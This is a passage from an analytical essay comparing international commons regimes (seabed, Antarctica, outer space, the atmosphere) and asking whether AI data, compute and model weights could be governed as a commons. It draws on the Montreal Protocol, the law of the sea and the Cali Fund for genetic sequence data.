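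Later that year the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles. About 60 countries had joined by early 2026. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. Supporters compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning the sea. Critics say that minerals under the seabed are a closer comparison. They also worry about the "safety zones" that the Accords allow around operations. Ice on the Moon is concentrated in a few craters near the poles, so a zone around one crater could amount to control of it. The wording of Article II can support either side, and no court has ruled. China and Russia have not signed the Accords and plan a lunar base of their own. All these rules were written before anyone had profited from lunar mining, but the states most likely to do the mining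 wrote the recent ones.

### The atmosphere

People could damage the upper atmosphere without claiming any of it. Companies had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, for more than 40 years before scientists warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required richer countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Later revisions required them to stop almost entirely by 1996 and gave poorer countries until 2010.

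The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the phase-out schedule for a chemical already on its list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The change then binds all parties, including those that voted against it, which is rare in international law. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

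The Protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Parties may not trade the listed chemicals with non-parties, so a country that stays out loses suppliers and customers. This penalty works like a fee on each extra animal in Hardin's pasture. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund for poorer countries' extra costs of switching. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on its board. Every UN member state now belongs to the Protocol.

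Parties to the Montreal Protocol report each year how much of the controlled chemicals they produce and trade, and a committee usually offers help to those that miss their targets before turning to penalties. Scientists can also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. So rules written after an industry has become profitable can still work, at least where a few companies make the product and can sell a substitute.

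Fossil fuels are a much harder case, because almost every business uses them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, submits a new one every five years and reports on its progress. A compliance committee can help countries that fall behind, but it can't punish them. In 2024 the parties set a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would still warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if all countries fulfilled their current pledges.

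The climate treaties don't restrict trade with countries outside them. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and in the same month President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the underlying 1992 convention. In a non-binding opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice found that customary law obliges all states, including those outside the treaties, to prevent significant harm to the climate. Other countries can also act through their own trade laws. The European Union, for example, charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them.

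### The four regimes compared

| | Oceans | Antarctica | Outer space | Atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is shared** | High seas: navigation and fish. Seabed: minerals | Access for science and peaceful use | Freedom to explore and use | The ozone layer and a stable climate |
| **Earlier claims** | Spain and Portugal; coastal states now control up to 200 nautical miles | Seven, now frozen | None before 1967; equatorial states claimed orbits in 1976 | None, apart from national airspace |
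| **Who decides** | High seas: flag states and regional bodies. Seabed: the Authority | Consultative parties, by consensus | National governments; a UN committee, by consensus | Ozone: the parties, partly by majority vote. Climate: each state sets its own target |
| **Checks on compliance** | Flag states; for mining, sponsoring states and the Authority | Inspection by other parties at any time | Each state supervises its own operators | National reports; measurements of the air; no penalties under Paris |
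| **Sharing of gains** | Fish: none. Minerals: a duty to share, but no agreed method | Free exchange of scientific results | A general duty, but no formula | Ozone: a fund for poorer countries' costs. Climate: finance goals |
| **If a powerful state stays out** | The United States prepares to license seabed mining itself | None has; members use vetoes instead | The main space powers ignore the Moon Agreement | Ozone: trade limits and funding drew in holdouts. Climate: no treaty penalty |
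| **Rules before or after profit** | Fishing: after. Seabed mining: before | Whaling and sealing: after. Mining: before | Lunar mining: before | After |

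## Does privately built AI that can be copied fit the model?

Nobody made the fish, seabed minerals or air that the four regimes cover. Companies build AI, mostly with their own money and within national borders, and anyone who has a finished model can copy it. Whether AI can be a commons depends partly on which layer of it one means.

### One model, layer by layer

BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022, is a good example because its makers published so much about it. They trained it on 384 chips in a French public supercomputer for nearly four months, or about 1.08 million chip-hours. No other laboratory could use those hours. The finished model is a file of roughly 350 gigabytes, and a thousand people can download it without leaving any less for the next person.

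To run the model uncompressed, each of those people needs a server with about eight chips of the kind used to train it. If all thousand ran their own copies at once, they would need about 8,000 chips, more than twenty times as many as BigScience used. They would need fewer if they shared copies, since one copy can serve many users, but a university with no chips would still get little use from a model it can download for free.

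The same two tests, whether a good is rival and whether it is excludable, give different answers for the five layers on Garrido-Merchán's list:

| Layer | Rival? | Excludable? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | No | Until someone publishes it | Club good, then public good |
| **Compute** | Yes | Yes, easily | Private good |
| **Model weights** | No | Until the developer releases them | Club good, then public good |
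| **Knowledge and evaluation** | Mostly not | Rarely | Close to a public good |
| **Energy** | Yes | Yes, through metering | Private good, though its emissions use up a common-pool resource |

None of the five is a plain common-pool resource like Hardin's pasture, though benchmarks come close. Anyone can use a published test, but once developers have trained their models on the answers, it is little use to anyone as a measure.

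Compute is the most clearly rival layer. Garrido-Merchán, drawing on work by Sastry and colleagues, adds that chips are easy to detect, count and withhold because so few companies make them. Compute is therefore one of the easiest layers to restrict access to, even though its scarcity most resembles a fishery's. A data centre's owner can prevent overuse by charging for computing time.

### Owners and borders

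The legal objection is that AI lies within national borders and has owners. Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, adds the practical difficulty that treaties mostly place duties on states, while a handful of companies hold much of the power over AI and often have more resources than the governments meant to supervise them. Domestic law also supports these companies. For example, contract law upholds their terms of service and intellectual property law protects their secrets. Even if the UN declared AI common heritage, those laws would stay in force until each state changed its own.

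A possible reply comes from environmental science. In a 2024 *PNAS* paper, which the P2P Foundation's *Planetary Commons* page quotes at length, Johan Rockström and colleagues argue that rainforests, permafrost and other systems that keep the Earth habitable are left off the usual list of global commons because they lie inside countries. They would define "planetary commons" by what systems do, "irrespective of where they are located". The countries, Indigenous peoples and communities that look after such a system would keep the main responsibility for it. Other countries would compensate them under a binding scheme, and a global institution would oversee the arrangement. Rockström and colleagues concede that this would challenge state sovereignty and vested corporate interests, and they leave most of the design to later work.

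The paper is about the Earth's physical systems, so it applies to AI only by analogy, but it does answer the point about location. Only a few countries develop advanced AI, but according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), governments cannot easily keep access to many models within their borders.

The analogy works less well for ownership. A rainforest stores carbon without anyone building it, so other countries mainly need its hosts to leave it standing, whereas a model does nothing until someone pays to train and run it. Richer countries could also compensate the poorer ones that host many of the forests, but the main hosts of AI are the United States and China, and it is hard to imagine Barbados compensating either of them. Defining AI by its function is therefore a much better argument for placing duties on host states,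 as a common concern does, than for shared ownership.

Figueroa's point about companies is serious but not decisive. Governments made chemical companies stop producing CFCs, and under the Outer Space Treaty they are responsible for private satellites. Treaties can constrain companies when the governments with jurisdiction over them are willing to act, which for AI mostly means two governments.

Moving the hardware into a legal commons would not change its ownership either. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia AI chip in November 2025, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a data centre in orbit would remain its company's property, and the state that registered it would keep jurisdiction and control. Other countries would share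 only the orbit, which the satellites would make more crowded.

### What copying uses up

Economists raise the different objection that copying a dataset or a model depletes nothing, so limiting copying would prevent useful work without conserving anything.

Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom answered a version of this objection in their 2007 work on knowledge as a commons, and Garrido-Merchán applies their answer to AI. One person's use of a dataset's content leaves no less of it for others, but users compete for the servers that store it and for the labour of the people who check it, document it and defend its licence. Wikimedia's experience supports this argument. A company that downloads its entire collection costs far more to serve than one more reader. In April 2025 the foundation reported that the bandwidth it used for downloads of images and other media had grown by 50% since January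 2024, largely because automated programs were collecting material for AI.

Heavy copying can also shrink the supply of open data. Garrido-Merchán reports that rights-holders are restricting the reuse of their work in response to AI training, which leaves less openly licensed material for later developers. This may be the closest parallel to overgrazing in the data layer, although copying leaves the original works intact and the loss comes from the owners' response.

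Neglect also damages shared resources. LAION-5B, an open index of more than five billion captioned images on the web, was a popular source of training data until December 2023, when Stanford researchers reported that it included links to child sexual abuse images. The organisation behind it took the index offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Garrido-Merchán contrasts it with Common Voice, a collection of speech in many languages that volunteers record for the project and place in the public domain. Both are open, but Common Voice was designed to obtain its contributors' consent.

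All this shows that somebody has to pay for upkeep, but needing upkeep is a weak test of what counts as a commons, because street lighting, a textbook public good, needs it too. The remedy also differs from Hardin's. Wikimedia might reasonably charge companies that download in bulk, but it would have no reason to cap how many people read or copy an article.

Garrido-Merchán's own definition relies less on rivalry than this argument suggests. He calls an arrangement a commons when a defined community decides together who may use a resource and on what terms, and he says rivalry makes such an arrangement harder to sustain. By that definition, AI is not naturally a commons, but people can choose to govern parts of it as one, as BigScience did. He also warns against sharing only one layer of AI. If a company publishes its weights but keeps its chips and training data to itself, users get a model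 but not the means to build the next one.

### Concentration or overuse?

A third objection is that companies sell access to AI and can refuse anyone, so the problem looks more like concentrated power than overuse. The usual remedies are competition law and public investment. The European Union's EuroHPC programme, for instance, pools publicly owned supercomputers across member states, and since 2024 it has been setting up "AI Factories" to open more of that capacity to AI developers. Such programmes widen access without making AI a global commons. Garrido-Merchán considers even the planned American equivalent only a "quasi-commons", because administrators would allocate the computing time and users would not make the rules.

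The reply is that safety is the resource at risk of overuse. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University working paper, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) define the commons as "society's capacity to benefit from AI without tipping into disaster". They compare it to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. A developer that rushes out a risky model uses up some of that capacity, regardless of who owns the model or how easily the company can exclude customers.

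LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, studied this problem with a mathematical model in which developers can follow or ignore ethical guidelines. Following the guidelines takes resources, nobody enforces them, and developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better, with some randomness. Cooperation was most likely when groups were small, following the guidelines took few resources, and participants thought the risk of collective failure was high.

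Whether a laboratory tests its AI carefully can depend on how likely it thinks a disaster is. Suppose five laboratories each expect to earn 10, and careful testing costs each of them 2. If any of them skips the tests, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that wipes out everyone's earnings. When the other four test, a laboratory expects 8 if it tests and 5 if it doesn't, so it tests. If it believes the chance of disaster is 10%, it expects 9 from skipping the tests, so it skips them. At 20%, it expects the same earnings either way, because the expected loss from skipping the tests equals the cost of testing.

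A laboratory's choice also depends on whether it trusts the others to test. If it believes that one of them is already skipping the tests, it faces the 50% risk whatever it does, and it expects 3 if it tests and 5 if it doesn't. Unlike one of Hardin's herders, a laboratory that can verify its rivals' restraint has good reason to show restraint too, so inspections might achieve a lot even without fines.

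The comparison with the atmosphere has limits. Governments can measure carbon dioxide in tonnes and divide it into quotas, but there is no such unit for the risk that a new model adds. Hausenloy and Dennis note that no evaluation can prove a model safe. Emissions also add up gradually, so a small country that ignores a climate treaty does little harm. If one careless laboratory could cause a catastrophe, as in the example, an agreement covering 95% of developers might still fail. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear safety and global health as well as climate change. The first two may be closer matches, since a single reactor accident or outbreak can harm many countries.

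Safety also conflicts with the case for opening up model weights. Hausenloy and Dennis point out that people can easily copy a released model across borders and onto any computer, so its developer cannot recall it. A regime that protected safety might have to forbid the copying that a commons in weights would encourage. Researchers disagree about how often this would happen. Garrido-Merchán reports that Kapoor and colleagues saw little evidence in 2024 that open weights added much to the most cited risks of misuse. Models have become far more capable since then, so their assessment offers limited reassurance now.

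The reply about safety makes the best case of the three for international rules, but it mostly supports limits and inspections. It doesn't justify giving anyone a share in a company's model or its profits. Hausenloy and Dennis propose a smaller role for the UN. They think it should build norms and consensus because it lacks the expertise and authority to regulate developers.

### Two attempts to make companies share

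The law of the sea provides a precedent for making companies share their own technology. Under the 1982 convention, a seabed miner had to offer its mining technology to the Enterprise, the Seabed Authority's planned mining company, if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. Developing countries that applied to mine could benefit from the same duty. The sale was compulsory, but on "fair and reasonable" commercial terms. President Reagan still listed the mandatory transfer of private technology among his objections to the convention in 1982.

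The 1994 agreement cancelled the duty to hand over technology. The Enterprise and developing countries must now look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they can't obtain it that way, the Authority may ask contractors and their sponsoring states to help, on commercial terms that protect intellectual property. Governments agreed to this change a few months before the convention came into force, so the duty never applied to any company.

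This is an awkward precedent for giving AI models common heritage status. The seabed minerals stayed common heritage, but the industrial states would not accept a duty to share the mining machines, even for payment, and model weights are much more like the machines than the minerals. Less money was also at stake then, since no company was mining the deep seabed commercially. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them. A commons regime for AI would come after those investments, and the companies that made them would expect compensation or fight the regime.

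Genetic data is a closer parallel for the data layer. Public databases hold the DNA sequences of plants, animals and microbes, which companies can download for free and use to develop drugs, cosmetics and crops. One company's use of the data does not reduce what is available to others. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, published by the London School of Economics, lists information technology companies among those that profit from this data without having to share the returns. Countries rich in biodiversity have objected to this for years, much as writers and artists now object to AI companies' use of their work.

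In November 2024 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity set up the Cali Fund to collect payments from such companies. Their decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), states that larger users "should" contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A company counts as large if its three-year averages pass two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, where national circumstances allow.

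The decision's list of sectors includes technical services related to sequence data, "including artificial intelligence". That covers a company that uses AI to design proteins from genetic data, but not one whose chatbot is unrelated to such data. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unlocking innovative potential and sharing value* (2026), a guide for companies, each firm may choose between the two rates. A firm with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would owe $10 million on revenue or $20 million on profit, so it would presumably choose revenue. A firm making a loss, as many AI start-ups do, could apparently choose profit and owe nothing.

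The Cali Fund's designers mentioned the possibility of raising $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026, some twenty months after it opened, the fund had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Three companies had paid, and two others had pledged a further $3,571. TierraViva AI, a British AI start-up, made the first payment, of $1,000, in November 2025. In Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*, the start-up's chief executive called the payment an "ice-breaker" for companies that were hesitating.

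Most companies are still hesitating. Payment is voluntary, and no country has passed a law to encourage it, so a company that pays takes on a cost its competitors avoid. Companies also want assurances about how the fund will spend the money, and they worry that national governments might charge them again for the same data. The drug industry's international federation argues that the scheme overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use genetic data to discover medicines. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told AFP that the small sum was not enough to judge the fund a success or a failure. But the sum is fairly good evidence that companies will not pay much for free data just because governments agree they should.

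Governments met in Yerevan in October 2026, where the 2024 decision had called for them to settle the thresholds and rates. The conference president's draft, again titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, instead reaffirmed the indicative rates and referred a study of them to a later meeting. The draft would allow early payouts only if the fund reached $150 million, more than 20,000 times what it had collected. According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), countries approved all the major texts in Yerevan and will next meet in Quito in 2028.

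In a letter headed *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the president had also asked ministers whether companies should pay on all their revenue or could choose to count only revenue from products that use sequence data. This question would be harder to settle for a similar fund for AI training data. A drug company can at least try to identify which medicines began with a particular sequence. A chatbot's developer trains one model on billions of pages and sells it for thousands of purposes, so it could rarely trace a sale to a particular page. A levy on total revenue would avoid the need to trace sales, but it would also apply to revenue that came from the developer's own engineering.
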